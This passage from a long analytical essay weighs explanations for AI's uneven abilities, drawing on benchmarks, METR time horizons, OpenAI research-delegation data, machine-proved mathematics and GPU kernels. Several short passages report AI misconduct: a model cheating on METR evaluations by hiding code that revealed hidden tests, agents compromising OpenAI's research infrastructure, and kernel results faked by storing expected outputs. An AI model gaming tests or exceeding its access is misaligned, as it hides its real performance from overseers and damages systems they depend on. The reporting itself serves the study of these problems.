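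The five models that scored highest on the second component were all versions of Claude, so Epoch AI named the component "Claudiness". This fits the company-effort explanation, because Anthropic had concentrated on agents that write code. If a single underlying ability determined performance in every field, that effort should have improved advanced mathematics just as much. The Scale Labs results from October 2026 offer a similar hint. Claude and GPT models led the software tests, while Meta's Muse models led in law and finance, though the companies may not have entered the same models in every test.

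Epoch AI describes two possible reasons for the general factor. In a "deep" world, models have a single underlying ability, and improving it helps with every task. In a "contingent" world, abilities are separate, but developers work on all of them at once because customers want models that can do many things. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds. Epoch AI regards Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent world, in which a company would have to pay separately for progress in each field.

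### Models and people on one scale

The Epoch Capabilities Index turns scores from many benchmarks into one number per model. It assumes that

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α shows how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. If α is 1, a score of 88% puts a model two units above the benchmark's difficulty, and a score of 27% puts it one unit below. The first model is then three units more capable than the second. Because every model and benchmark goes on the same scale, the index can compare models that have never taken the same test.

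A single score is misleading when comparing AI models with people. Most people find simple visual puzzles easy but do little better than chance on graduate science questions, while many models show the opposite pattern. A later version of the index therefore uses four scales and treats groups of people, from average adults to committees of experts, as additional models.

By August 2026, the best models scored above every human group on the scale for scientific knowledge and reasoning, but human experts still led on the scale for abstract puzzles. On the scale for long tasks in which a model acts as an agent, the best models had just reached the level of a skilled person without special expertise. The fourth scale consists mostly of old question-answering tests that nobody has run on the newest models, so it can't show how those models compare with people.

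Programming did not get its own scale. SWE-Bench Pro and the Remote Labor Index were both among the benchmarks that best defined the scale for agents, which suggests that software engineering and freelance design require some of the same skills. The best models still score very differently on the two, because benchmarks that require similar skills can differ in difficulty.

These results depend heavily on assumptions. The available scores fill only 6% of the table of models and benchmarks, and the calculation settled on one answer only with the added assumptions that experts were at least as good as other people on every scale and that new versions of a model usually improved. Even then, four of ten runs placed the human groups somewhat differently. The science scale also gives credit for broad recall, and every model since 2023 scores above the human groups on it, though few scientists would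 say that the 2023 models were better at research than scientists were.

### Where progress sped up

If models were good at software because they are made of software, they should be good at all kinds of programming, and this shouldn't depend much on how developers train them. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) partially tests this by comparing four measures of progress: the capabilities index, METR's time horizon, a combined mathematics score and WeirdML, a benchmark in which a model has five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools.

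The first three showed strong evidence that progress accelerated around the arrival of reasoning models in 2024. Developers train these models to work through a problem at length before answering. Progress was about two to three times as fast for reasoning models as for earlier ones. The institute cautions that these measures focus on programming and mathematics, where companies wanted improvement and a computer can check the answers. Progress may not have sped up as much in fields without such checks.

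WeirdML, also a programming test, showed no acceleration. Epoch AI suggests that companies had not trained models for its unusual conditions. If so, the type of training mattered more than whether the task involved code, which fits the verifiability and company-effort explanations better than the substrate argument. But only about a year of WeirdML data predates reasoning models, so a speed-up could have gone unnoticed.

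Another, simpler cause may be that benchmarks became more sensitive to the skills that were improving, which could make steady progress look faster. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, an essay on measuring AI, points out that many new benchmarks appeared at about the same time as the reasoning models, and that most of them tested mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning. Benchmarks released since 2024 separate strong models from weak ones about 1.5 times as sharply as older ones.

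METR's horizon similarly joins a set of very short tasks to a set of longer ones, so its agreement with the index is weaker evidence than it seems. Whichever account is right, the faster progress appears in the fields where both training and testing had concentrated.

### The lack of a common unit

The essay's main objection is that nobody has a unit for measuring AI ability. A mathematics test is good evidence about which of two people is better at mathematics, but poor evidence about how much better. A person who gets six answers right isn't 50% better at mathematics than one who gets four.

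The capabilities index doesn't solve this, since its intervals come from the assumed shape of the curve, and other curves would fit the scores about as well. Measuring ability in human time leads to odd conclusions, even though time looks more like a real unit. METR's horizon was 293 minutes for Opus 4.5 and 719 minutes for Opus 4.6. If ability were proportional to the horizon, the gain from one version to the next would be larger than all AI progress up to Opus 4.5. The essay suggests that the time people need grows exponentially with a task's difficulty. Steady gains in ability would then appear as exponential growth in the horizon.

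AI ability is harder to compare across fields than within one. If one model passes more of the same software tests than another, it is reasonable to call it better at software. But calling a model better at software than at law requires deciding how many passed tests are equivalent to a good contract. The best available method is to compare the model with human professionals in each field, though the result then depends on which professionals take part.

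A measured time horizon can depend heavily on who is timed. METR found that its own engineers were about ten times as fast as outside professionals at tasks taken from maintaining METR's code, so timing different people could change a horizon by a factor of ten. The 2025 gap between software and computer use was 40 to 100 times, so a tenfold change would not eliminate it. Mathematics, science and software were all within about a factor of four of each other, and timing different people could easily reverse their order.

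The objection therefore rules out precise claims about how far software is ahead, and most claims that it is ahead of mathematics at all. It is a much weaker objection to the finding that AI agents lag badly at long computer tasks and physical work. Judges can also compare an AI's animation with a professional's and see that a client would reject it, without needing a universal unit of ability.

### What benchmarks leave out

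A second objection is that benchmarks contain a skewed selection of tasks. As Wei acknowledged, tests that are hard to mark tend not to become popular, which can make the evidence for the verifiability explanation look stronger than it is. Researchers also tend to publish tests that models can't pass yet but may pass within a year or two, so published benchmarks favour fields where progress is about to happen.

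Companies can also train their models on the same kinds of task. According to the January 2026 note on METR's website, anything a computer can grade can become a training environment. To avoid exaggerating a model's real-world skill, benchmark builders therefore have to make more realistic tasks than the AI companies do, which is hard.

GDPval and the Remote Labor Index use human judges, which reduces the bias towards tasks that are easy to mark. AI does well on office documents that are hard to mark automatically, which is evidence that ease of checking isn't the only cause of differences in AI ability. But it does badly on many visual projects, which are also hard to check. These two kinds of work differ in other ways, including how much text they involve, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of ease of checking.

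Both tests also give the agent one set of instructions and grade one final result, while office workers can ask what a client meant, show a draft and change their minds after a meeting. Epoch AI's 2025 discussion of time horizons uses email as an example. Most emails take much less than an hour to write, and models write them fluently, but a model can't accept an invitation properly without knowing the user's plans and whether the user wants to go.

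The Remote Labor Index excludes projects that need direct contact with a client, physical work or a long wait to see whether they succeeded, such as improving a website's search ranking. METR notes that management and nursing are the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States, and that the nine benchmarks in its comparison barely test the main skills of either. Much of the economy still has no scores to compare with those for code.

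## Where the strength stops inside software and AI research

The October 2026 benchmark scores for software ranged from near-perfect on long open-source tasks to much lower on writing software tests. AI systems' performance in AI research is just as uneven. In November 2026, METR and OpenAI each published new measurements of that performance, using tasks closer to researchers' daily work.

### Longer tasks and tests of judgement

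By early 2026, METR was running out of tasks hard enough for the best models. In January, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, had predicted that the longest 50% time horizon on its software tasks would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. Within weeks, METR estimated that Opus 4.6 had already reached 12 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) concluded that her forecast was much too conservative. But the 12-hour estimate was imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few very long tasks and had often guessed how long a person would need for them.

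Cheating made the models harder to measure. In June, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run with the same agent software. In its intermediate submissions for one task, the model hid code that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another task, it extracted source code that described the expected answer. The model's estimated time horizon depended heavily on how METR counted these attempts.

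*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements on 20 November. It added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, and found that the time horizon was doubling every 3.6 months. At that rate, the horizon would grow about tenfold in a year.

The growth rate is probably more reliable than the horizons. METR's original analysis treats the human time for each task as exactly known, although it may rest on a few attempts or a guess. ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for this uncertainty in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, and the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. If the timings had a systematic error as large as the differences between people, the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. However, the analysis could not check whether METR had given its harder tasks to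 more skilled people, which could also distort the doubling time.

METR also tested two kinds of judgement that matter in AI research. In one test, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's researchers scored the designs. A good evaluation has to be hard to cheat and measure something worth knowing, and no program can check whether what it measures is worth knowing. In the other test, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

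Press accounts of the design test make the models sound weaker than METR does. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review, says that METR employees considered none of the designs useful. METR rates newer models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Both accounts could be right, since a design could barely meet METR's standard without being one that its staff would want to use. Either way, the models were improving at a task with no automatic check, but two such ratings can't give a growth rate to compare with the 3.6 months.

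The test of philosophical arguments probably used Language Model Conceptual Argumentation, a collection of rated arguments that METR (2026) also used to evaluate Opus 5.5 in September. Research judgement includes telling good arguments from bad ones, because researchers often have to choose between explanations before anyone has run the experiment that would settle the question.

Some work falls between coding and pure judgement because it has a clear goal but limited opportunities for feedback. The NanoGPT Speedrun is a public competition to train a small language model as fast as possible. METR uses a constrained version, the Budget NanoGPT Speedrun, in which experiments use up a budget, so an agent has to choose which ones are worth running. Claude Mythos 5.2's strong results on this task were one of the main reasons METR (2026) considered it a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on verifiable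 tasks. AI systems can therefore do well with limited feedback, at least when success is a single number and each experiment is fairly small. METR still thought it unlikely that Mythos 5.2 could fully automate AI research and development.

The division between checkable work and judgement doesn't explain every strength and weakness. *Exploring the capabilities spike with METR's time horizon* searched METR's records of agents at work for simple properties that might explain why they are so much better at some tasks than others. It found little or no support for any proposed explanation, though the author attributes this mostly to limits in the data and analysis.

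### What OpenAI's researchers hand over

METR writes its own tasks, but OpenAI can observe what its researchers ask agents to do. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) used an AI classifier to judge whether agents had succeeded and how long a person would have needed for the same work. Between January and July, success rates generally rose for tasks of several lengths. But in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, the researcher had to step in at least once.

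In the study, the agents mostly wrote code for research and infrastructure in January. By August, they were doing much more of every type of work, especially technical help and monitoring training runs, but high-level planning was still a minimal part of their output.

That alone doesn't prove that agents are bad at planning, because OpenAI measured output in tokens, and a decision to abandon a project may take one paragraph while its code takes thousands of lines. But OpenAI says that people still set its research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue.

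A second study, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), followed in November. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that by then agents were completing 46% of delegated tasks that would take a person two to four hours without human help, up from 23% in March. Researchers also complained about the quality of the agents' code and analysis.

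Agents' success rates vary widely around the average, depending on the type of work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex inference coding. Checking a training run involves looking for signs of trouble in existing measurements. Inference code runs a finished model, and changing it may require keeping the answers correct while reducing memory use and delay across many chips.

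The failures in inference coding are some evidence against the substrate argument. Inference code uses a model's weights to produce answers, so it is about as close to the model's own workings as programming gets. If being a program helped AI understand programs, one might expect it to help here. The data explanation fits the weakness better, since leading companies keep much of this code private. But complex inference tasks may also be harder than checks on training runs, for people as well as for AI.

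In September, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of building an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. A system could meet this definition and still fail more than half of the shorter tasks when working alone, because an intern can ask for help. A company that wanted to leave agents unattended for days would need them to meet the stricter standard of working without help.

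### How a changing mix of tasks affects the figure

Researchers decide which tasks to give to an agent, and those decisions change as the agents improve. This can hide progress. Suppose an agent succeeds at 60% of routine tasks and 20% of open-ended ones, and researchers give it equal numbers of each. Its overall success rate is 40%. A better version succeeds at 70% and 30%, so researchers trust it with more difficult work, and three-quarters of its tasks are now open-ended. The new overall rate is

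0.25 × 70% + 0.75 × 30% = 40%

The agent has improved at both kinds of work, but the average has not moved.

The bias can also make an agent look better than it is. If researchers learn which tasks the first agent tends to fail and stop delegating them, its success rate will rise even though the agent hasn't improved. With nine routine tasks for every open-ended one, the rate would be 0.9 × 60% + 0.1 × 20% = 56%. Comparing tasks of similar length removes only part of this bias, because two three-hour tasks can differ greatly in difficulty.

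In its September study, OpenAI found that researchers were delegating longer and higher-level tasks over time. This suggests that its success rates understate the agents' progress, although researchers may also have become better at choosing tasks and writing instructions. To separate these effects, OpenAI could give old and new agents the same sample of past requests, or at least report success rates separately for each kind of work.

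The classifier introduces other uncertainties. OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome it could not determine. If these were mostly open-ended, the remaining tasks would make the agents look better than they are. Counting only unassisted success could make them look worse, because it treats an agent that needed one short hint the same as one that produced nothing. A researcher who gave one minute of advice and got three hours of work back would probably not consider that a failure.

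### Do company data contradict the benchmarks?

The technology writer Ramez Naam argues that they do. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares the data from OpenAI, and similar figures in Google's model card for Gemini 4, with forecasts based on METR's time horizon. The argument runs as follows:

1. Influential forecasts extend METR's trend to predict when AI will do work that takes people months or years.
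2. METR's tasks have clear outcomes that a computer can judge, and most real work is messier.
3. OpenAI and Google now have data on real work, and the agents' horizons there are far shorter.
4. At OpenAI, the horizon for 80% success grew much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts imply.
5. People should therefore stop treating the forecasts as a guide to what AI can do in practice.

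Naam estimates that the best models available on 1 September would have had an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours on METR's tasks. That is 133 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 177 times Google's, which implies internal horizons of about 12 and 9 minutes. When Naam uses the same models for both measurements, the ratios fall to 33 and 41. For AI 2027, a well-known scenario in which AI improves itself very quickly, the ratios are 111 and 114.

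These gaps are too large to ignore, but the two sides of the comparison measure different things. METR gives an agent a self-contained task with full instructions, while an OpenAI researcher may send a short request that assumes knowledge of last week's experiments. An agent that asks a sensible question may no longer be counted as succeeding unassisted. Also, Naam estimated the METR horizons from the models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index instead of using measured ones, and critics have questioned whether that index is the right measure.

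Measuring at 80% success also enlarges the gap, because the 80% horizon falls further below the 50% horizon when the curve of success against task length is flatter. The formula in METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) implies that the 50% horizon is 2^(1.39/β) times the 80% horizon, where β is the slope, or about five times at METR's usual slope of 0.6. OpenAI's figures suggest a flatter curve. If agents succeed at 80% of 12-minute tasks and 46% of tasks of around 2.8 hours, the slope is about 0.4 and the 50% horizon is just over two hours, or 11 times the 80% horizon. The 33-fold gap would therefore shrink to about 15-fold at 50% success. This estimate is approximate because it assumes that both OpenAI figures count success in the same way.

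Naam's critics have also suggested that some real requests are impossible. A researcher may ask for an analysis of data that no longer exist, or for a fix to a fault that isn't in the code. Nobody outside the companies knows what share of requests are impossible. If the share were 15% at every length and the agent followed METR's usual curve on the rest, it would have to succeed at 94% of the possible tasks to reach 80% overall. Its 80% horizon would be about a fifth as long as if every request were possible, while its 50% horizon would still be two-thirds as long. If more than 20% of requests were impossible, even a perfect agent would have no 80% horizon.

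Whether growth looks slow also depends on the success rate used to define the horizon. OpenAI's success rate on tasks of two to four hours rose from 23% to 46% between March and the autumn. With a slope between 0.4 and 0.6, that means the 50% horizon doubled roughly 1.7 to 2.6 times in about seven months, or once every three to four months, which is close to the rate METR found. The 80% horizon could have grown more slowly over the summer if agents were getting better at long tasks but kept failing some short ones for reasons that skill can't fix, such as missing information.

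Another objection is that Anthropic may be well ahead of OpenAI and Google. Outsiders can hardly check this, because in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

Naam is right about the level of ability. A one-day horizon on METR's tasks does not mean that a company can expect an agent to finish a day of ordinary research. Even after the correction for slope, a 15-fold gap remains. But the gap doesn't make METR's chart wrong about the tasks it covers, and the available figures don't establish that progress on real work is slow. A constant 15-fold gap would delay a given ability by about four doublings, or 14 months at METR's current rate. Forecasters and their critics need to find out whether the gap is constant, which would take several more rounds of company data.

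### Large programs and unfamiliar code

Size alone does not put a software project out of reach for AI agents. Cotra's essay mentions agents that wrote a web browser or a compiler, or moved a very large game to another system, each of which would take a person weeks or months. The results were imperfect but better than expected from the agents' measured time horizons. These projects all have unusually exact specifications. For example, the rules of a programming language define what a compiler should do, and the agent can test the compiler on existing programs.

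MirrorCode, a benchmark by Epoch AI and METR, tests whether an agent can rebuild a real program from scratch, sometimes working alone for weeks on tens of thousands of lines of code. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports a best score of 56% as of July 2026. The copy only has to match the existing program, so the agent never has to decide what users need. A good score is therefore strong evidence that an agent can build something large to a fixed design, but much weaker evidence that it could have designed the program.

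Most programmers spend their time changing existing code. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tested models on this kind of work with 100 tasks from 87 open-source projects in 11 languages. Engineers who knew each project requested changes that nobody had published, so a model could not have memorised the answers. OpenAI had stopped reporting results on SWE-bench Verified in February after finding evidence of such memorisation and faults in 59.4% of the 138 problems it audited.

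Half of the requests were 148 words or fewer, while the engineers' own solutions typically changed 471 lines in four or five files. An agent had to work out how distant parts of a project fitted together and which unwritten conventions the code followed. The rules barred the engineers from making a task difficult by withholding facts that the agent could not find in the project.

Each task has a list of weighted criteria, most of which a program can check. Some criteria are blockers, which cap the total score if the agent fails them. For example, an agent that meets criteria worth 0.8 of the total but fails a blocker with a cap of 0.6 scores 0.6. A few tasks also have absolute conditions, such as leaving the project's tests untouched, and an agent that breaks one scores zero.

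| Model | Average score |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 67.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 63.7% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 46.5% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 40.0% |
| Qwen 3.8 Max, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Grok 4.6 | 32–34% |

These averages include partial credit, so they overstate how often the agents completed the tasks. The four models in the last two rows earned full credit in only 1.0% to 3.8% of their runs. On 80 of the 100 tasks, none of the seven models earned full credit in all five of its attempts. A change that meets 40% of the requirements may be of little use to someone deciding whether to merge it, though it might still be a useful first draft.

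Vrdoljak and colleagues chose the final tasks because they were hard for current models, so the scores don't measure how often agents succeed at ordinary changes. The scores also don't show that a human newcomer would do better, since each solution came from someone who already knew the project. Toptal, the company behind the benchmark, hires out freelance engineers, so it has an interest in showing where they are still needed.

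Vrdoljak and colleagues note that on DeepSWE, another collection of original tasks, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Gemini 3.8 Flash did about as well as the two leaders, with all four models scoring between 71.4% and 72.3%. On ExpertCrowd-SWE, the same four range from about 33% to 67%. Models that score almost the same on one software benchmark can therefore differ by a factor of two on another, even when both benchmarks use new tasks in real projects.

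Human employees become familiar with a company's software over their first few months. In July, Epoch AI also released EBR-bench, which has models play a complex board game repeatedly, and found little evidence that they learned from experience. Playing a board game is very different from working on a codebase, and an agent can keep notes on a project. But if the result carries over, an agent making its hundredth change to a company's software may understand it less well than a person who had made the first ninety-nine.

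### Systems that people are using

ExpertCrowd-SWE runs its agents on isolated copies of projects with no internet connection. An engineer maintaining a live payment system faces further difficulties. A fault may appear only under heavy traffic, or only when two other companies' services respond in the wrong order, so tests on a copy may all pass. A bad repair can also lose customers' payments, which can't be recovered by restoring the previous day's code.

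Such work is therefore harder to practise than coding. A training program can let a model attempt the same bug fix eight times, but it can't replay a real failure with thousands of real customers. Simulations will help with common faults, but the rare failures that do the most damage are harder to simulate because engineers often haven't thought of them.

OpenAI staff report that agents excel at troubleshooting the company's research infrastructure. Several teams used to hold office hours for researchers whose experiments had gone wrong, but attendance fell during 2026 and one team stopped holding them. Posts in a main internal support channel also declined, and OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel that picked up the questions. These declines suggest that agents can troubleshoot a complicated private system in practice, though they don't prove that the agents' answers were right.

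Letting an agent repair a live system is also riskier than letting it diagnose a fault, because a wrong diagnosis can waste a researcher's afternoon, while a bad change can break the system for everyone. In July, OpenAI temporarily shut down a service used for training after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. For live systems, a company needs to know how much damage an agent might do when it fails, which a success rate doesn't measure.

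### More code and more useful software

More code from an agent doesn't necessarily mean more useful software, even when the code is good. In 2025, METR ran a trial in which 16 experienced open-source developers worked on their own projects, with AI randomly allowed for some tasks and forbidden for others. AI slowed them down by 19%, according to *METR's Time Horizon Metric Reveals AI's Exponential Task Gains*, a summary of METR's work. The developers believed it had made them faster.

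The models in that trial date from early 2025, so the slowdown is out of date, but it is still a good reason to distrust people's impressions of how much time AI saves them. METR tried to repeat the experiment with newer tools, but many developers no longer wanted to do tasks without AI. Leaving out those tasks, which were probably the ones where AI helped most, would make it look less useful than it was. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) points to other methods, including automated analysis of the records that coding agents leave.

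Counts of output can also mislead. A developer told to double the number of pull requests can split each change into two, and a change may be unnecessary even if nobody reverses it.

Even useful code may be slow to reach users. If AI let a team write three times as much code but publish only 1.5 times as many releases, the team would be writing twice as much code per release.

Some of the extra code might improve quality without leading to another release. Still, releasing software also involves reviewing changes and deciding what to build, and faster coding does little to speed up either. When one step takes much less effort, the others make up a larger share of the work.

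AI companies face the same problem in measuring their own research. By mid-August, the median OpenAI researcher was using more than $600 of computing a day on agents, at customer prices, and the top tenth were using more than $7,000. The agents ran for 3.1 working days for every day of human labour. Researchers presumably wouldn't use them so heavily if they were useless, but they don't pay for the computing themselves. Experiments per researcher also reached a record in August, though OpenAI had far more computing power than a year earlier. OpenAI cautions that the amount of code, though easy to count, is hard to relate to research progress.

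## Which explanation fits, and whether the lead spreads

All four explanations imply that AI should be good at ordinary programming, so success there doesn't show which is right. Less typical work is more informative because the explanations predict different levels of performance on it.

### Six cases where the explanations disagree

The table gives a rough judgement of what each explanation would imply if it were the only cause of AI's strengths, next to what researchers have found.

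| Case | Substrate | Training data | Verifiability | Company effort | Found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research mathematics | No special strength | Moderate | Strong | Strong | Strong |
| GPU kernels | Strong | Weak | Strong | Strong | Strong, with tools and many attempts |
| Rare programming languages | Strong | Weak | Strong | Weak | Nearly as strong as common languages |
| Operating a screen | No special strength | Weak | Strong | Moderate | Well behind coding, but improving |
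| A model's own workings | Strong | Weak | Weak | Weak | Weak and unreliable |
| Choosing directions in AI research | Strong | Weak | Weak | Strong | Weak, but improving |

The substrate argument fits the last two rows worst. If being a program helped a model understand programs, it should understand its own network best, yet models often describe their own workings incorrectly.

Rare programming languages provide the strongest evidence for the substrate argument. Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) reports that AI systems do nearly as well on MirrorCode, the test of rebuilding whole programs, in languages with little public code as in common ones. On a simple version of the data explanation, the drop should be larger. But people who know one programming language learn the next one faster, and a model could likewise apply what it learned from Python to a rare language.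 Its skill in the rare language would then still come from data, though mostly from data in other languages.

AI was slow to learn to use graphical interfaces, and a lack of training data explains this better than verifiability does. People seldom write down where they click, but a program can often check whether an agent has changed the right setting or booked the right flight.

The company-effort explanation is hard to test because companies don't publish how they divide their budgets. If effort is inferred from success, the explanation fits every row. The last row is a more useful test, because OpenAI has publicly made an automated researcher its goal, and people there still set the research priorities. So far, effort has not been enough for work whose results nobody can check quickly.

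### Mathematics

Mathematics is the most informative row. A computer can check a proof, but no AI system is built out of theorems about prime numbers.

AI has improved at mathematics very quickly. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath*, high-school mathematics was still a challenge for AI in mid-2024, but by the end of 2025 AI systems were solving problems that only top human experts were expected to solve. In May 2026, OpenAI published a counterexample to a 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Within a week, human researchers had adapted its main technique to disprove another major conjecture, according to The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems and mathematicians have mixed feelings*. By December, *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) described the leading systems as superhuman at finding solutions to open problems,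 with dozens solved in a few months.

On 6 October, OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems from most areas of mathematics. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) reviewed the collection in *On mass-produced math*. OpenAI had given an unreleased model about 4,000 problems and published results on roughly 9% of them. It counted 63% of the 372 as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. The average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, which Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate would cost $100 to $1,000. Only 21% of the results were counterexamples and most were general proofs, so the model was not simply searching for cases that broke a rule.

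About 42% of the results came with a complete proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Proofs without this check are less certain. By 10 October, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs from the collection and repaired 14 others, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for mathematics at this level.

One of the checked results concerns the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. The relevant zeros all lie in a vertical strip of the complex plane, with real parts between 0 and 1. The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, is that they all lie on the centre line, at 1/2. Until October, mathematicians had ruled out zeros only in a thin, narrowing sliver at the edge of the strip. OpenAI's model proved that none have a real part above 7/8. Because the zeros are symmetrical about the centre line, none have a real part below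 1/8 either, so a quarter of the strip contains no zeros.

Six weeks later, the number theorist Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, working with Claude, proved the whole hypothesis. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) describes the argument. Stepanov's method had already settled a similar question about curves over finite number systems, using polynomials that vanish many times over at the same points. Ordinary whole numbers have no obvious equivalent of this repeated vanishing. Alpöge credits Claude with the decisive idea of imitating it with a long chain of theta lifts, a tool from a different part of number theory.

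Alpöge released the proof as about 17 million lines of Lean. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) reports that in later checks all 175,187 files compiled, the theorems relied only on Lean's three standard axioms, and a second checking program, written independently of Lean's own, found no errors. On 25 November, Luke Sernau, colleagues at Anthropic and Claude posted a version of about 76,000 lines, which also passed every check.

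The two proofs needed very different amounts of human help. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) cites Quanta Magazine's contrast between Alpöge's long, expert-guided work with Claude and OpenAI's October results, most of which came from a single prompt. OpenAI's zeta result was an exception to its usual procedure and probably took much more computing. The October results are therefore better evidence of what a model can do alone than the Riemann proof, which shows what an expert and an AI can do together.

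AI still fails at most open problems. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom gave five AI systems 68 problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, all still open in August 2026, with a budget of $300 per problem. Every answer had to be a Lean proof. GPT-6 Astra solved 3%, or about two of the 68. Bloom chose the problems for their interest and difficulty, and few mathematicians would solve even one in an afternoon.

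### What mathematics does to the substrate argument

The substrate argument is meant to explain why AI is better at programming than at other work. It is compatible with AI being good at mathematics, but these results make it doubtful that programming stands out. Whatever made AI good at number theory could also have made it good at code, and its substrate need not have contributed.

The order in which AI learned mathematical skills is also hard to reconcile with the argument. A few years ago, djbinder recalls, people mocked leading models for being unable to multiply numbers reliably. If the exactness of the chips carried over to the model, AI should have learned arithmetic first.

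A defender of the substrate argument could partly explain the mathematics results as coding results, because a Lean proof is itself a program. Cutting 17 million lines to 76,000 without changing the theorems is a lot like a software engineer tidying up an old system. However, more than half of OpenAI's results came without a complete Lean proof, and the steps that mattered most were ideas about numbers, such as trying theta lifts, which no one would think of just from knowing how to write Lean.

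The defender could also say that neural networks are made of mathematics, mostly matrix multiplications. In that case, we might expect AI to do best at the mathematics of computing. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) lists a faster way of multiplying matrices, but only 73 of its papers, about a tenth of the release, are on theoretical computer science. We can't tell whether the model succeeded more often there without knowing how many of the 4,000 problems came from each area. But the most celebrated results were in number theory, which has little to do with how a network runs.

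The claim about access holds up better. Mathematics needs no laboratory, and a model can read the literature, write an argument and run a proof checker on a computer. But contracts and court judgments are just as easy for a model to access, and there has been no comparable leap in law. Access seems to be nearly necessary for rapid progress, but it isn't enough on its own.

The obvious candidate explanation is automatic checking. The Riemann proof is very hard to follow, which is the kind of flaw that training on automatic checks would produce. Its 17 million lines contained no comments, a version in ordinary prose ran to more than 250,000 pages, and when Maier wrote about it in November, nobody, including Alpöge, could explain it from beginning to end. Lean checks only whether a proof is correct, so a proof can pass however hard it is to follow. This is weak evidence, though, because the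 proof may also be long because the problem is hard.

Mathematics doesn't settle the choice between checking and company effort, because it has had plenty of both.

### GPU kernels

Kernels offer another way to separate the explanations. Public examples of excellent kernels are scarce compared with ordinary programs, and writing an excellent kernel takes unusual expertise. *Optimizing CUDA like a Human* (2026) says an engineer has to understand the chip's design, its layers of memory, the order in which it carries out instructions and the manufacturer's programming tools. But anyone with the right chip can measure how fast a kernel runs.

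Several AI systems now write kernels that run faster than a standard baseline. The baseline is PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, in its ordinary mode, which runs operations one at a time. *LLM4LLM* (2026) compares the systems' published speedups over this baseline on the second level of KernelBench, a collection of kernel-writing tasks. A speedup of 2 means that the AI's kernel takes half as long.

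| System | Average speedup |
|---|---|
| AI CUDA Engineer | 1.4 |
| QiMeng-Kernel | 1.2 and 1.3 |
| STARK | 2.7 |
| KernelSkill | 2.8 |
| CUDA-L1 | 3.6 and 6.6 |
| KernelBlaster | 10.2 |

(Where there are two figures, they come from different NVIDIA chips.)

The averages make some systems look better than they are, because one very large speedup can outweigh many small ones. Suppose a system makes three kernels twice as fast and a fourth 100 times as fast. The ordinary average is 26.5, but the geometric mean, which multiplies the four numbers and takes the fourth root, is 5.3. KernelBlaster's geometric mean is 2.6, about a quarter of its ordinary average. QiMeng-Kernel beat PyTorch on 66% of the tasks on one chip and 86% on the other, but it more than doubled the speed on only 8% and 12%, respectively.

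These gains are real, but PyTorch's ordinary mode is fairly easy to beat, and the best human kernel engineers would be a harder comparison. Kernel benchmarks can also be gamed, like other automatic checks. *LLM4LLM* warns that a model without restrictions may appear to have written a very fast kernel when it has only stored the expected outputs of a fixed test or skipped the calculation altogether.

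This row counts against the simplest version of the data explanation, since AI does well despite the shortage of training examples. Developers can also get around the shortage. NVIDIA did so by generating practice kernels and keeping the fastest as training data, which was possible because kernel speed can be measured.

The substrate argument also implies that AI should do well here, but its method looks nothing like a native sense for code. *Optimizing CUDA like a Human* describes an agent called Kernel Pro that relies on special profiling tools to turn the chip's measurements into plain-English advice, much as an expert would for a junior colleague. The agent also searches NVIDIA's public library of fast kernels for code to build on, then repeatedly tries a kernel and measures the result. A model that could directly predict how a kernel would behave on a chip would need the advice, the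 library and the repeated testing much less.

By contrast, OpenAI's agents usually failed at complex inference coding. Inference code is as close to a model's workings as a kernel is, but the engineer has to balance several goals instead of improving one number. We would expect this difference in results if feedback quality mattered more than how close the code is to the model.

### Whether skill at code carries over

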